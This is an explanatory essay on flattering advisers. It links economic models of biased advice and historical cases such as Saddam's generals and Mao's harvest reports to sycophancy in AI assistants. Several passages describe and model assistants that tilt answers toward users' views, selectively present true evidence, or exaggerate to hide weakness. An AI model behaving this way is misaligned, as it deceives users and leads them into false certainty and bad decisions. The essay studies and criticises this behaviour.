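In a simple version of the model, where all errors follow a bell curve and nobody starts with a view, the worker gives the supervisor's opinion a weight of k = (W + S) / (W + S + H). W, S and H are the average squared errors in the worker's evidence, the supervisor's opinion and the worker's reading of that opinion. An honest worker would also give the supervisor's opinion some weight, since the supervisor may know something, but that weight would be only W / (W + S + H).

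Suppose the three errors are equal, the worker's evidence points to 100 customers a day, and he thinks the supervisor expects 160. His honest estimate is 120, but he reports 140. If he knew her opinion exactly, he would repeat it. Even if his evidence were perfect and he knew the answer was 100, he would still report 130.

The supervisor can't easily undo the distortion, because she doesn't know what the worker thinks she believes. Suppose she actually expects 150 customers and assumes he knows it. She will work backwards from his report of 140 and conclude that his evidence pointed to 120, when it pointed to 100.

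A flat wage would remove the worker's reason to guess his boss's opinion, but also his reason to work hard. The firm therefore has to choose between a well-researched report that leans towards the boss's opinion and an honest one that is less thoroughly researched. Prendergast finds that the firm may do better to give up incentive pay in order to get honest reports. He also expects the pressure to conform to make firms centralise more decisions.

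In *Ingratiation and Favoritism in Organizations*, Rusinowska and Vergopoulos (2016) studied a different kind of manager, one who favours workers whose opinions resemble hers. Their worker also reports a weighted average of his own opinion and the manager's, but misreporting makes him worse off, so the strength of the incentive matters. The weight he gives the manager's opinion depends on the square of how much her evaluation affects his pay. If he starts by giving her opinion a weight of one third, halving the effect of her evaluation on his pay can reduce that weight to one ninth, with effort held fixed.

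Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can avoid Prendergast's trade-off and secure both effort and honesty. For example, the worker can report his evidence and his guess at the supervisor's opinion separately. If the firm then combines the two and pays him according to the result, he gains nothing by distorting his evidence. Such a contract requires the firm to know roughly how reliable everyone is, which may be why few workplaces have anything like it.

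### Where training resembles the contract

A user who rates an assistant's answer is often in the supervisor's position. She asked because she didn't know, so she judges the answer partly by what she already believes, and her question contains hints of that belief. Answers that combine the evidence with a guess at her opinion will tend to score best, and training makes such answers more likely.

This could happen even if every user sincerely wanted the truth. The same mechanism underlies Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters reward agreement when they share the user's mistake. A rater who simply finds agreement pleasant is more like the manager who plays favourites. Prendergast's formula also implies that an assistant will agree more when it has a clearer view of the user's opinion (a smaller H). That fits the rise in agreement that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured when they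 gave assistants a profile of the person asking.

The analogy between Prendergast's worker and an AI assistant fails on effort. Prendergast's firm tolerates some flattery because it needs the worker to gather information, whereas an assistant doesn't choose to be lazy to save itself trouble. The remedy of a flat wage has no good counterpart either, because a developer who ignored approval altogether would lose much of the information about which answers people find useful. Developers can, however, score some answers, such as those in mathematics, against known facts instead of a supervisor's opinion.

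An AI company also has less reason than Prendergast's firm to prevent bad advice. The firm loses money when it acts on a bad report, so it has a reason to design a better contract. The AI company doesn't own the café that its user opens, so bad advice hurts it only if she notices and leaves.

Cheng and Reshidi (2026) argue in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* that agreement can be advantageous even when nobody rewards it. They imagine a company that advertises its assistant's reliability in a field such as graduate mathematics. A user with a tax question doesn't know whether the assistant is equally reliable on tax, and the company wants it to appear so.

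A company that wants a weak assistant to pass for a strong one should make it exaggerate its departures from the user's opinion rather than agree with her, because a well-informed adviser has reason to depart further from what the listener expects than an ill-informed one does. In one example, the assistant is much less reliable on the user's topic than advertised. If she never checks its answers, the company does best to multiply every departure from her opinion by about 1.8. The best factor falls to 1.19 if she checks a quarter of the answers at random, and is still 1.06 if she checks them all.

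The direction reverses if she mainly checks answers that surprise her. Checks can reveal that an assistant is weak, and she is less likely to check answers close to her own opinion. When the chance of a check rises from zero for fully expected answers to a quarter for very surprising ones, the company's best policy is to shift about 85% of answers towards what she already thinks. Removing the reward for agreement from training would not remove this incentive.

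Cheng and Reshidi assume that a company deliberately sets how its assistant shades answers and that the user understands the policy. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update instead describes a mistake in scoring. Cheng and Reshidi's model predicts that sycophancy should vary by topic and fade where the assistant is nearly as good as advertised, which the usual explanation based on training was not designed to predict. The model also includes rarely checking answers one already agrees with, a habit many users probably have.

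### How much an approval is worth

A little arithmetic shows how flattery affects the listener. Suppose a ruler's plans are equally likely to be good or bad. His adviser always approves a good plan, and approves a bad one with probability q. After one approval, the ruler's justified confidence that the plan is good is 1 / (1 + q).

Approval from a strict adviser, who approves one in five bad plans (q = 0.2), justifies 83% confidence in the plan. Approval from a lenient adviser, who approves four in five (q = 0.8), justifies only 56%, slightly more than the ruler had before he asked. A ruler who mistakes the lenient adviser for the strict one will be 83% sure when he should be 56% sure. In the simplest form of discounting, a ruler who knows q adjusts for it and is not overconfident, even though he hears the same praise.

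A ruler who discounts a lenient adviser's approval can correct his own overconfidence, but he still lacks the bad news that the adviser withheld. Out of 100 plans, the strict and lenient advisers both approve 50 good ones, but the strict adviser also approves 10 bad ones and the lenient adviser 40. If the ruler acts on every approval, he will carry out four times as many bad plans with the lenient adviser, even if he knows these figures. If he acts only when he is at least 75% sure that a plan is good, the lenient adviser's approval is never enough, because only about 56% of the plans that adviser approves are good. The ruler then avoids the 40 bad plans but gives up the 50 good ones.

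Asking more people helps only if they make up their own minds. The table gives the ruler's confidence after several approvals of one plan.

| Approvals | Belief of a ruler who thinks q is 0.2 | Justified: independent advisers, q = 0.8 | Justified: one source echoing the ruler, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 56% | 56% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% | 56% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 90% | 56% |

Ten lenient advisers who judge independently are worth consulting because a bad plan has only about one chance in nine of being approved by all of them. When a single source that echoes the ruler approves a plan ten times, the last nine approvals add nothing. Much the same would be true if the woman with the café plan asked an assistant about it every evening for ten days. Results for several assistants trained on similar ratings would probably fall somewhere between those in the last two columns.

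In this example the advisers reject only bad plans, so a single rejection proves that a plan is bad, even when it comes from the lenient adviser. Real assistants sometimes find fault with good plans, but when one that nearly always approves says that the rent is too high, its user should still take that more seriously than its praise.

### Why known flattery need not mislead

The adviser in that example follows a fixed habit. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) instead models an adviser who chooses his words to get his way and a listener who knows it. The adviser knows a number that the listener needs, but wants the listener to act on a different one.

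Suppose a king must decide how many soldiers to send to a border. Only his general knows the right number, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100,000. The general always wants 10,000 more than the right number, and the king knows this. If the king believed exact figures, the general would add 10,000 to the right number. The king would then subtract 10,000, the general would add more, and soon the king could learn nothing from an exact figure.

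Crawford and Sobel proved that an adviser in such cases can credibly give only a range. Here the general can credibly say only whether the right number is below or above 30,000. The king sends 15,000 soldiers if he hears "below" and 65,000 if he hears "above", the middle of each range. A general who knows that 30,000 is right would like 40,000, which is equally far from both. If the right number is lower, he prefers 15,000, and if it is higher, he prefers 65,000, so he has no reason to lie.

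The king isn't fooled, since on average he sends the right number of soldiers. But he doesn't learn exactly how many are needed, and this often leaves the general worse off too than if the king could trust him. Crawford and Sobel also found that advice can carry more information when the two sides want more similar things. A general who wanted only 2,000 extra soldiers could credibly tell the king which of five ranges the true number fell in, while one who wanted 25,000 extra could tell him nothing useful. Praise loses its meaning in a similar way at a court where everyone praises, until the king can infer only that a plan called "brilliant" isn't obviously disastrous.

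Even an adviser who shares nearly all of the listener's aims may distort his advice. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who recommends one of several projects to someone who may reject them all. He values the projects as she does but gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them. Because he fears a rejection, he tends to recommend the project that will look better to her, even when another would be better for both of them. His motive is more forgivable than the ambition of Plutarch's flatterers, but it can still lead her to choose the worse project.

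Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, apply discounting to AI assistants. In their model, users who expect a certain amount of sycophancy correct for it and recover the underlying information, so the amount doesn't affect their choices. Sycophancy sways users only if there is more of it than they are used to, or if they don't expect it.

An assistant's user has one advantage over the king, because she knows that the answers lean towards whatever she has just said. But she does not have a steady q. A king could observe a courtier's habits over years, whereas an assistant's habits can change with an update, and they also vary with the topic and the wording of the question. Anyone who had learned by March 2025 how far to trust ChatGPT's praise would have trusted it too much in late April.

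### Why a ruler might keep the worse adviser

A ruler can't recover the information that a lenient adviser withholds, so he ought to replace that adviser with a strict one. Many rulers, including Saddam Hussein, have done the opposite. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives a reason other than vanity. An able minister is better at judging whether a plot against the ruler would succeed, so he is better at choosing when to join one. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the paper's model the first of the trade-off between loyalty and competence.

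To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half of all plotters are strong enough to win with the vizier's help and the other half would fail even with it. Staying loyal is worth 4 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 6, and joining a failed one is worth 0, because the ruler kills him. An able vizier can tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he joins the strong ones, and half of all plots overthrow the ruler. A dull vizier can't tell them apart, so he always stays loyal, because joining would be worth only 3 to him on average.

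A ruler who hires the dull vizier serves his own interests at the country's expense. Egorov and Sonin conclude that weak and vulnerable dictators are especially likely to make this choice. Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar preference from how well a subordinate could do without the dictator. A subordinate whom no other ruler would employ has every reason to keep the dictator alive.

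None of this carries over to a person choosing an assistant, who has no reason to fear a coup from a competent one. But a ruler surrounded by mediocre men who agreed with him may have chosen them to avoid a coup, so his court is poor evidence that flattery had clouded his judgement. People may well choose a flattering assistant because they enjoy flattery, and the advice books' accounts of vain princes are a better guide to that case.

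In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*, a 2013 column for The Moscow Times, one of the people who developed the viziers model compared it to the simplified atom taught in school physics, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates or forecasts. Likewise, the numbers given here for the general and the shop show which way a change moves the result, but values such as a loyalty of 4 are not estimates for real viziers.

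### How an ideal reasoner can become certain and wrong

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* that flattery is a danger even to a user who revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require, given what she assumes about her sources. The discounting result, by contrast, suggests that a sufficiently rational user has little to fear from flattery.

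In one simulation, a user starts out 50% confident in a true claim, such as "vaccines are safe." In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random with probabilities that match her current belief. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one of them.

An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, making it up if necessary. The chatbot is sycophantic in a proportion π of rounds and impartial in the rest. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of eleven values of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

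With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened. It happened significantly more often when only one answer in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every answer was. A chatbot that is always sycophantic gives her no information about vaccines. It strengthens whichever opinion she voices first, which makes her more likely to voice it again. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, did less harm at every level.

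Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot has a 40% chance of giving her evidence that supports it. For a sycophantic chatbot that can choose between two true pieces of evidence, the chance is 64%. The user treats each piece as though the chatbot had picked it at random, so she does not correct for the biased selection.

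This user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot is impartial. She makes the same mistake as the ruler who takes the lenient adviser for the strict one, but repeats it over a hundred rounds. Her overconfidence doesn't contradict Crawford and Sobel's model, because the listener in that model knows the adviser's bias. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) identify the same assumption, that the examples an assistant offers are a fair sample.

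Chandra and colleagues then dropped the assumption. Their informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its answers, and she estimates how often it is sycophantic (π) as the conversation goes on. She fell into false certainty much less often. Her risk was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of answers were sycophantic, but it declined from 60% upwards because she could detect flattery that frequent. A chatbot limited to true statements was harder for her to detect and did more damage than one that made things up.

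Probability theory limits that damage. If a reasoner starts at even odds and models her source correctly, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a given falsehood is at most one in 99. For the informed user, this limit applies to her average chance across all the values of π she thought possible, so her chance can exceed it with some chatbots only if it is lower with others. The naive user's chance was one in two in the worst case. Most of the danger in these simulations therefore comes from not suspecting the chatbot, and a much smaller part comes from not knowing how much to suspect it. Chandra and colleagues point out that the smaller part still matters for a product with a billion users.

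In these models, flattery is harmful when users don't know q or π and harmless otherwise, at least as far as their confidence is concerned. We can't learn from the models whether real users know these values, whether they check only the answers that surprise them, or whether they count the tenth approval from one assistant as a tenth opinion, because each model simply assumes an answer. The experimental evidence so far doesn't favour the most pessimistic assumption. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants behaved as though they adjusted for an assistant's usual sycophancy, though not for additional sycophancy.

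## Case histories of rulers told what they wanted to hear

The models do not show whether real rulers knew how far to trust the people who praised them. Saddam Hussein's last years in power offer unusually good evidence, because the American forces that overthrew him also captured his government's papers and many of his generals. Kevin Woods and a small team spent two years studying both. Their report, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), describes for the American military how the war looked to Iraq's leaders.

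### Saddam Hussein in 2003

Iraqi officials had good reason to lie to Saddam Hussein. In 1982, at a low point in the war with Iran, he asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that Saddam step down for a while and return once there was peace. Saddam had him taken away at once, and according to a relative, the minister's wife received his body in pieces the next day. A brigadier general later spent over a year in prison for suggesting that American tanks might be better than Iraq's.

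Much of the lying was more ordinary. In 2000 Saddam learned that about seventy military vehicles would not run, and he told his son Qusay to deal with it. Mechanics took the money for repairs but only cleaned and painted the vehicles. When inspectors had drivers try to move them across the vehicle park, none started. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, so he gave orders to keep the truth from him.

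Saddam's officers sometimes told him the truth. In December 1995 General Raad Hamdani told a military conference that there was no point in rebuilding a heavy army for American aircraft to destroy again. He said Iraq should switch to light infantry and prepare for guerrilla war. Saddam replied that if Hamdani were right, all the officers in the room would be dead, but that they were alive and had won the 1991 war. The other speakers were frightened and changed their talks. The air force had been about to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996, but instead reported that it would be stronger by then.

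Hamdani later commanded a corps of the Republican Guard, the best-equipped part of the army. The officers who fell silent may therefore have overestimated the danger, though their fear was understandable after what happened to the health minister.

On 18 December 2002 the Guard's chief of staff presented a new plan for defending the country with coloured rings around Baghdad. It replaced a plan that professional planners had worked on for years. When the Americans reached the first ring, every unit would withdraw to the next at the same moment, and in the last ring they would fight to the death. The plan ignored the rivers around the city and did not explain how units could retreat together under air attack. Nearly all the generals applauded it. When Hamdani objected, Qusay told him that Saddam had already signed it. That same month some Guard commanders resolved to tell Saddam how poorly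 prepared their troops were. His secretary met them beforehand and said, "You must make him happy", so they lied to Saddam.

After the invasion began in March 2003, officials of the ruling Ba'ath party reported that they were holding the cities along the Euphrates and inflicting heavy losses. They still held the cities because the Americans were bypassing them on the way to Baghdad, but the losses were imaginary. One militia claimed 42 tanks and 49 armoured carriers near Karbala on 25 March alone. On 30 March Saddam's secretary had the foreign minister tell France and Russia that Iraq would accept only an unconditional withdrawal, because it was "now winning". American tanks were then refuelling for the final push a hundred miles south of the capital, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions*, a summary of an article by Woods and two colleagues.

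Hamdani, whose corps was defending the southern approaches, met Qusay and the heads of the army on 2 April. The defence minister had brought a message from Saddam that the attack from the south was a trick and the real one would come from Jordan, in the west. Hamdani answered that the main American force was coming through Karbala and would soon reach a bridge over the Euphrates. He had been asking to blow up the bridge since 23 March. The army's chief of staff said that Saddam was right. Minutes later a caller reported American armour approaching the bridge. Most of the generals did not believe it and went back to discussing where to lay minefields west of the city.

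All three ways of doing harm were present. Qusay and the party officials withheld bad news. Saddam also chose commanders who posed no threat to him. One general told the researchers that the head of the Special Republican Guard, the force closest to the palace, got the job because he was not clever enough to threaten the regime or brave enough to join a plot. According to the Council on Foreign Relations summary, he spent most of the war in hiding. Egorov and Sonin's model predicts this preference for dull viziers.

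Saddam's confidence was the third problem. Woods told reporters that Saddam had corrected his senior officers' assessments of the 1991 war and declared it a victory because Iraq had stood up to 33 nations (Miles, 2006, *New Report Provides Insights into Saddam Hussein Regime*). Saddam also forbade his intelligence services to analyse American politics because he considered that his own specialty. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis therefore doubts that accurate reports would have saved him. Even Hamdani's preferred defence, with troops fighting from inside the cities, would probably have led to more American deaths without changing the outcome.

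Some of Saddam's worst decisions stemmed from fear of a coup and had little to do with flattery. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Saddam's Delusions* discussion, Woods recalled asking the captured defence minister why the regime had feared a coup more than an invasion. The minister replied that "the closest knife to the belly is the real threat". After the 1991 war, rebels had taken every province but one. The army rarely trained and its commanders could not meet freely, which made a coup harder to organise but left the army useless against the Americans.

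Some evidence also supported the Jordan theory. On the first day of the war, American attacks silenced at least 34 observation posts, many of them in the western desert. Russian intelligence also reported on 24 March that an American division was sailing for the Jordanian port of Aqaba. A ruler whose officers all spoke freely might still have expected an attack from the west.

The generals who told these stories had lost a war and were talking to the side that beat them, so they had a strong motive to blame Saddam, who could no longer answer. The evidence for Hamdani's foresight comes mainly from Hamdani himself. But captured documents confirm that false reports came from the front, and the study also records that Hamdani misjudged the route of the American marines.

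### Mao and the Great Leap Forward

The false reports that Mao Zedong received during the Great Leap Forward helped cause a famine. Mao launched the Leap in 1958 to industrialise China within a few years, moving millions of peasants into factories and the rest into large communes. Officials competed to announce record harvests, which they called "sputniks" after the Soviet satellite. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that the highest announced rice yield rose in eight weeks from about 25 tonnes a hectare to about 450. Chinese rice fields today average around seven. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their 1958 harvests, Jilin by 13% and Shandong by 308%.

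The leaders in Beijing suspected exaggeration. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, allowed for it and estimated the harvest at 425 million tonnes. He guaranteed at least 375 million. The true figure was about 200 million. Tan was right to discount the reports, but unlike the supervisor in Prendergast's model, who knows how strongly her workers shade their reports, he had no way of knowing how much to take off.

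Other sources of information had failed too. The state had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not signal a shortage, and the newspapers were printing the exaggerated harvest claims known as "sputniks." The director of the national statistics bureau advised his provincial colleagues to report whatever pleased their local leaders but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them, so accurate numbers existed a few levels down in the bureaucracy.

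Because the leaders believed they had a surplus, they cut the area sown with grain by about a tenth in 1959. The harvest fell by 15% that year, yet the state took at least 10% more grain than the year before and exported a record 4.2 million tonnes. Fan and colleagues estimate that four million people died of the famine in 1959 and ten million in 1960. Estimates of the total death toll range from 16 million to more than 30 million.

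He and Wu (2025) explain in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* that the state set each area's grain deliveries according to its reported harvest, so officials who had exaggerated their harvests had to find the extra grain. They accused farmers of hoarding and ransacked their homes.

In July 1959, at a party meeting in the mountain resort of Lushan, the defence minister Peng Dehuai wrote Mao a long letter criticising the radicalism of the Great Leap Forward and the false reports of high yields. The letter did not mention famine. Mao purged him and began a harsh new campaign against "rightists", as the party called its critics. Local officials took this as a warning, so they kept reporting good harvests and hid the famine deaths.

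How much Mao knew about the famine is still disputed. Fan and colleagues try to infer it from how grain moved. Beijing decided how much grain each province sent away, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. Where the famine was worse, those officials were selling back more by 1959 or earlier. Beijing gave the worst-hit provinces no such relief until 1961. The researchers conclude that the provinces knew about the famine and Beijing did not. But a government that knew and did not care would have moved grain the same way.

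Thomas Bernstein thinks Mao knew enough to act. He writes in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960* (2006) that in late 1958 Mao strongly condemned practices that were starving and exhausting peasants, and recognised that the pressure on officials was a major cause. But Mao revived the same policies after the clash with Peng. Bernstein's 2013 review of *The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962*, a collection of party documents, adds that headquarters circulated a report of hunger in sixteen provinces as early as April 1958. In March 1959 Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Some scholars take this literally, but Bernstein calls it hyperbole because Mao worried shortly afterwards about 25 million people at risk of starving. Still, he thinks Mao more or less forgot about them from late that summer.

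The same documents show how hard it was to remind Mao of the famine. One county secretary in Guizhou ordered the police to hold back a hundred letters. Officials intercepted a letter to Mao in which a party propagandist described mass starvation, and the propagandist was publicly humiliated and sent to hard labour. A report that more than a million people had died in a single prefecture, Xinyang, finally reached Mao in October 1960 and shocked him. Bernstein's evidence and that of Fan and colleagues fit together fairly well: Mao had heard enough by the summer of 1959 to know what to ask about, but by purging Peng he made it far less likely that anyone would tell him.

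Mao then turned to people who had no harvest figures to defend, which he could have done two years earlier. He sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report on conditions. His deputy, Liu Shaoqi, spent two months in his own home district. The government imported grain, took less from the villages and sent workers back to the land. Deaths fell to about two million in 1961, although peasants on average kept less grain that year than in any other year of the Leap. Of the cases here, this one offers the strongest evidence that withheld bad news did the damage, because the policy changed when the news reached him.

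The comparison with AI assistants depends partly on whether officials lied from ambition or from fear. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen 2011) makes the best-known case for ambition. Some provincial leaders were full members of the party's Central Committee, while others were alternates who could still hope for promotion to full membership. Alternates took about 3% more excess grain from their provinces, where death rates were about one per thousand higher.

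That finding is now in serious doubt. In a notice attached to the article, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura – Expression of Concern* (2023), the editors of the American Political Science Review warned that it may contain errors that make its core findings unreliable, and that the original data are unavailable. Kung (2014) had already used another method in *The Emperor Strikes Back*, comparing officials ranked just above and just below the cut-off for full membership. The gap in grain-taking was three times as large in that comparison. This supports the idea, but Kung also co-wrote the article in question.

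There is better evidence that officials exaggerated out of fear. In 1957 and 1958, just before the Great Leap Forward, the party punished about half a million people as rightists, many of them officials. A study of about 1,400 counties by He and Wu found that where this purge was heavier, officials later exaggerated more and took more grain, and more people died. The purge did not noticeably speed up the turnover of county party secretaries, so it probably worked by frightening the officials who remained.

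Because counties with heavy purges might have been different to begin with, He and Wu also compared counties that the communists had captured at different times in the civil war. Those captured later had more purge victims and, afterwards, more famine deaths. A leader who hated praise but punished his critics would have received the same harvest figures.

### Stalin and the warnings of 1941

Joseph Stalin was much better informed than Mao but made a mistake on the same scale. For months before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, he received warnings from agents in Berlin and Tokyo and from the British government. David Murphy's *What Stalin Knew* (2005) describes these warnings at length. On 17 June his state security chief forwarded a report from a source in the German air force that preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time. Stalin wrote on the report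 that the source was a "disinformer", and added an obscenity.

Stalin dismissed the warnings of a German invasion because he believed that Hitler would not start a second war before finishing with Britain, and would make demands before attacking. The British had an obvious motive for frightening the Soviet Union into the war, and several warnings had named dates on which nothing happened. German intelligence encouraged his belief by spreading stories that the troops in the east were there to prepare for a landing in England or to back up an ultimatum. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that these stories succeeded because they made the wrong explanation clear and attractive.

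Yes-men had a part in Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion of 1941. Stalin had executed several heads of military intelligence before Filipp Golikov took over. In March 1941 Golikov sent him a summary that included a version of the German plan close to the real one, but concluded that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation from the British, or perhaps even the Germans. Whether or not Golikov believed this, it let him report the facts without contradicting Stalin.

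Stalin's case is closest to inflated confidence, but his confidence rested more on his own reasoning about Hitler than on anyone's praise. He already had dozens of independent reports, so another would have made no difference.

### Lyndon Johnson's White House

President Lyndon Johnson's advisers on the Vietnam War deferred to him even though disagreeing would have risked only their access and careers, not their lives.

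George Reedy, Johnson's former press secretary, compared the White House to a royal court in *The Twilight of the Presidency* (1970). Nobody there, he wrote, tells a president to go and soak his head when he is being unreasonable. Meetings look like debates, but only the president's vote counts, so everyone watches him. The group adopts the first firm opinion that seems to please him, without quite deciding to, and moves on to how to carry it out. Reedy thought a president needed equals who could argue with him, and that no employee could fill that role.

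James Thomson, an Asia specialist who left the government in 1966, wrote in *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an essay in The Atlantic in April 1968, that people who did argue were tamed by their colleagues. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had doubts about the war, so the others encouraged him to act as the official devil's advocate and invited him from time to time to make his case. Ball could feel that he had done his duty, the rest could feel that they had heard the other side, and the escalation continued. Johnson would greet another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Reedy, too, remembered that people took little notice of Ball's objections because they expected him to object, so predictable dissent can lose its value, as flattery does.

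Thomson also described what he called the effectiveness trap, in which an official keeps quiet about one decision so that people will still listen to him about the next, then reasons the same way when the next one comes. Some of the people who might have objected had left before Johnson took office. In the early 1950s the State Department drove out many of its best China specialists after politicians blamed them for the communist victory there, and the colleagues who stayed learned to be careful.

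Johnson nevertheless received the bad news. Ball wrote him long memoranda predicting failure. Vice President Hubert Humphrey argued against escalation in February 1965, and Johnson responded by shutting him out of discussions of Vietnam. Johnson was not especially confident himself. In a recorded telephone call in May 1964, he told his national security adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for and didn't think the United States could get out.

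The selection of advisers is therefore the harm that best fits Johnson's case, but it explains only part of his decision. He feared the political consequences of losing a country to communism, and might well have sent the troops even if Humphrey had been in every meeting. There is also some reason to discount the accounts by Reedy and Thomson, since both had left by the time they wrote, and people who leave a court seldom think well of those who stayed.

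### Putin in February 2022

Much less is known about Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine. The best public evidence is a meeting of his security council that Russian television broadcast on 21 February 2022. Putin asked his officials, one after another, whether they supported recognising two breakaway regions of eastern Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, stammered, and Putin told him to speak plainly. Naryshkin then said he supported making the regions part of Russia, and Putin told him that wasn't the question. The broadcast shows senior men who were afraid of giving the wrong answer in public, but it can't show what they had told Putin in private.

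The claim that Vladimir Putin's advisers misled him about the war in Ukraine comes from his opponents' intelligence services. In late March 2022, American and British officials said that people around him were too frightened to tell him how badly the war was going. The Kremlin denied this, and the officials did not publish their evidence. They were also describing reports made after the war began, which could not have caused his decision to start it.

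Huw Dylan, David Gioe and Elena Grossfeld argue in *The Autocrat's Intelligence Paradox* (2023) that the way Putin managed his intelligence services made honest strategic assessment difficult. The argument is plausible but can't be confirmed without access to the Russian archives. Many Western analysts, who had nothing to fear from Putin, also expected Kyiv to fall within days.

### Choosing disasters and reading them backwards

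These stories only partly support their usual moral, that flattery ruins rulers. Fear explains much of what happened in Iraq and China, and Stalin and Johnson had most of the facts.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Suppose that 80 of every 100 rulers have flattering courts, and that flattery has no effect on their decisions. If ten of the hundred fail, about eight of those ten will have had flatterers. A historian who studies only the ten will find that most had yes-men, and may well blame them. To see whether flattery made a difference, he would need to look at the other ninety too. The American landing at the Bay of Pigs, which did much to make the idea of groupthink famous, also drew scholars' attention because it failed.

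Saddam's earlier record is a partial check on the claim that flattery brought him down. He ran much the same kind of court for over twenty years, and with it he survived eight years of war against Iran, the defeat of 1991 and the uprising that followed. His yes-men therefore can't explain why he fell in 2003 and not before. The American decision to go all the way to Baghdad is a better explanation.

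Historians also know which warning came true, while Stalin had to pick it out from others that had already proved wrong and from a good deal of deliberate deception. If the Americans really had attacked from Jordan, historians would probably remember Hamdani as the general who moved troops without permission and left the capital open.

These objections don't apply to some of the evidence. The study by He and Wu compared counties under the same ruler and the same policy, including many where relatively few people died, so it did not select cases by their outcome. Because China changed course in 1960 and 1961, we can also compare the same government before and after it learned the truth. Comparisons of many states, such as Tyler Jost's, are similarly rigorous on a larger scale. These comparisons are better evidence that suppressing information kills people than any number of anecdotes about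 vain rulers.

### An adviser nobody can punish

The woman with the café plan can't imprison her assistant or send it to a labour camp, so the fear that explains much of what happened in Iraq and China can't be why the assistant doesn't tell her about the two closures.

The Chinese purge suggests one way a tolerant listener might still get bad advice. It ended before the Leap began, but it kept shaping what officials reported. An assistant is likewise trained before any user meets it, so the woman's patience with criticism won't undo a habit of agreeing that it learned in training.

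Golikov's report is a more useful warning for her than Saddam's terror. An assistant may accurately list the two closures and the high rent, then conclude that the café is a wonderful opportunity. She would have all the facts but might remember only the conclusion. She can guard against this by asking only for the facts and drawing her own conclusion.

Ball's position as devil's advocate is easy to recreate by accident. Someone who ends every planning session by asking for the arguments against her plan can feel she has heard both sides without changing anything. It would help to write down beforehand what would change her mind, such as a rent above a certain share of the takings.

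She could also repeat the mistake of the grain quotas. Suppose the assistant guesses, to please her, that the café will have 150 customers a day, then uses that number in a budget, a staffing plan and a loan application. By the third document the guess looks like an established fact, and she has borrowed money from the bank based on it. She can check the number more easily than Mao could check the harvest, which he had to send his bodyguards across the country to do. She can spend a morning counting the people who walk past, or write to the owners of the cafés that closed without a county secretary opening her letter.

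## Studies comparing many governments and companies

Case histories of ruined rulers leave out rulers who had just as many flatterers and did well. Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing a large group of governments or companies first and then checking how each one fared. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost did this for international crises, using data on how leaders in 152 countries took advice between 1946 and 2015.

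### How governments organise advice

Jost looks at the rules that connect a leader with the diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers who advise on war and peace. He asks whether these officials can easily tell the leader what they know, and whether each agency can see what the others know.

In an integrated system, officials sit on the bodies where the leader decides policy, and they check one another's reports. India moved towards such a system in the late 1990s, when it set up a National Security Council.

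In a siloed system, each agency can reach the leader but doesn't share its information with the others, so the agencies can't catch one another's mistakes. The book's *Introduction* gives the example of Pakistan in 1999, when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif sent forces across the line of control in Kashmir. Sharif believed other countries would not object strongly, although Pakistan's diplomats knew they probably would.

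A fragmented system excludes officials from the leader's decisions, so they have little reason to look for information. India had this kind of system under Jawaharlal Nehru. In 1961, he set up military outposts on disputed land along the Chinese border because he thought China was unlikely to retaliate. His defence advisers feared that India could not hold the outposts, and India lost the war that followed in 1962.

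Yes-men are mainly a problem of fragmented systems. *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (Jost, 2023) argues that officials in these systems shape their information to fit what the leader already believes. It argues that officials in siloed systems instead shape it to suit their own agency. For example, an army in a siloed system that wants a war may exaggerate its chances of winning, whatever the leader thinks.

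Jost compares countries by counting the crises each one started without achieving its main aims. Since the Second World War, states have failed in more than half of the crises they started. States with integrated systems were less likely than the others to start a crisis and fail in it. The difference is statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it could still be small.

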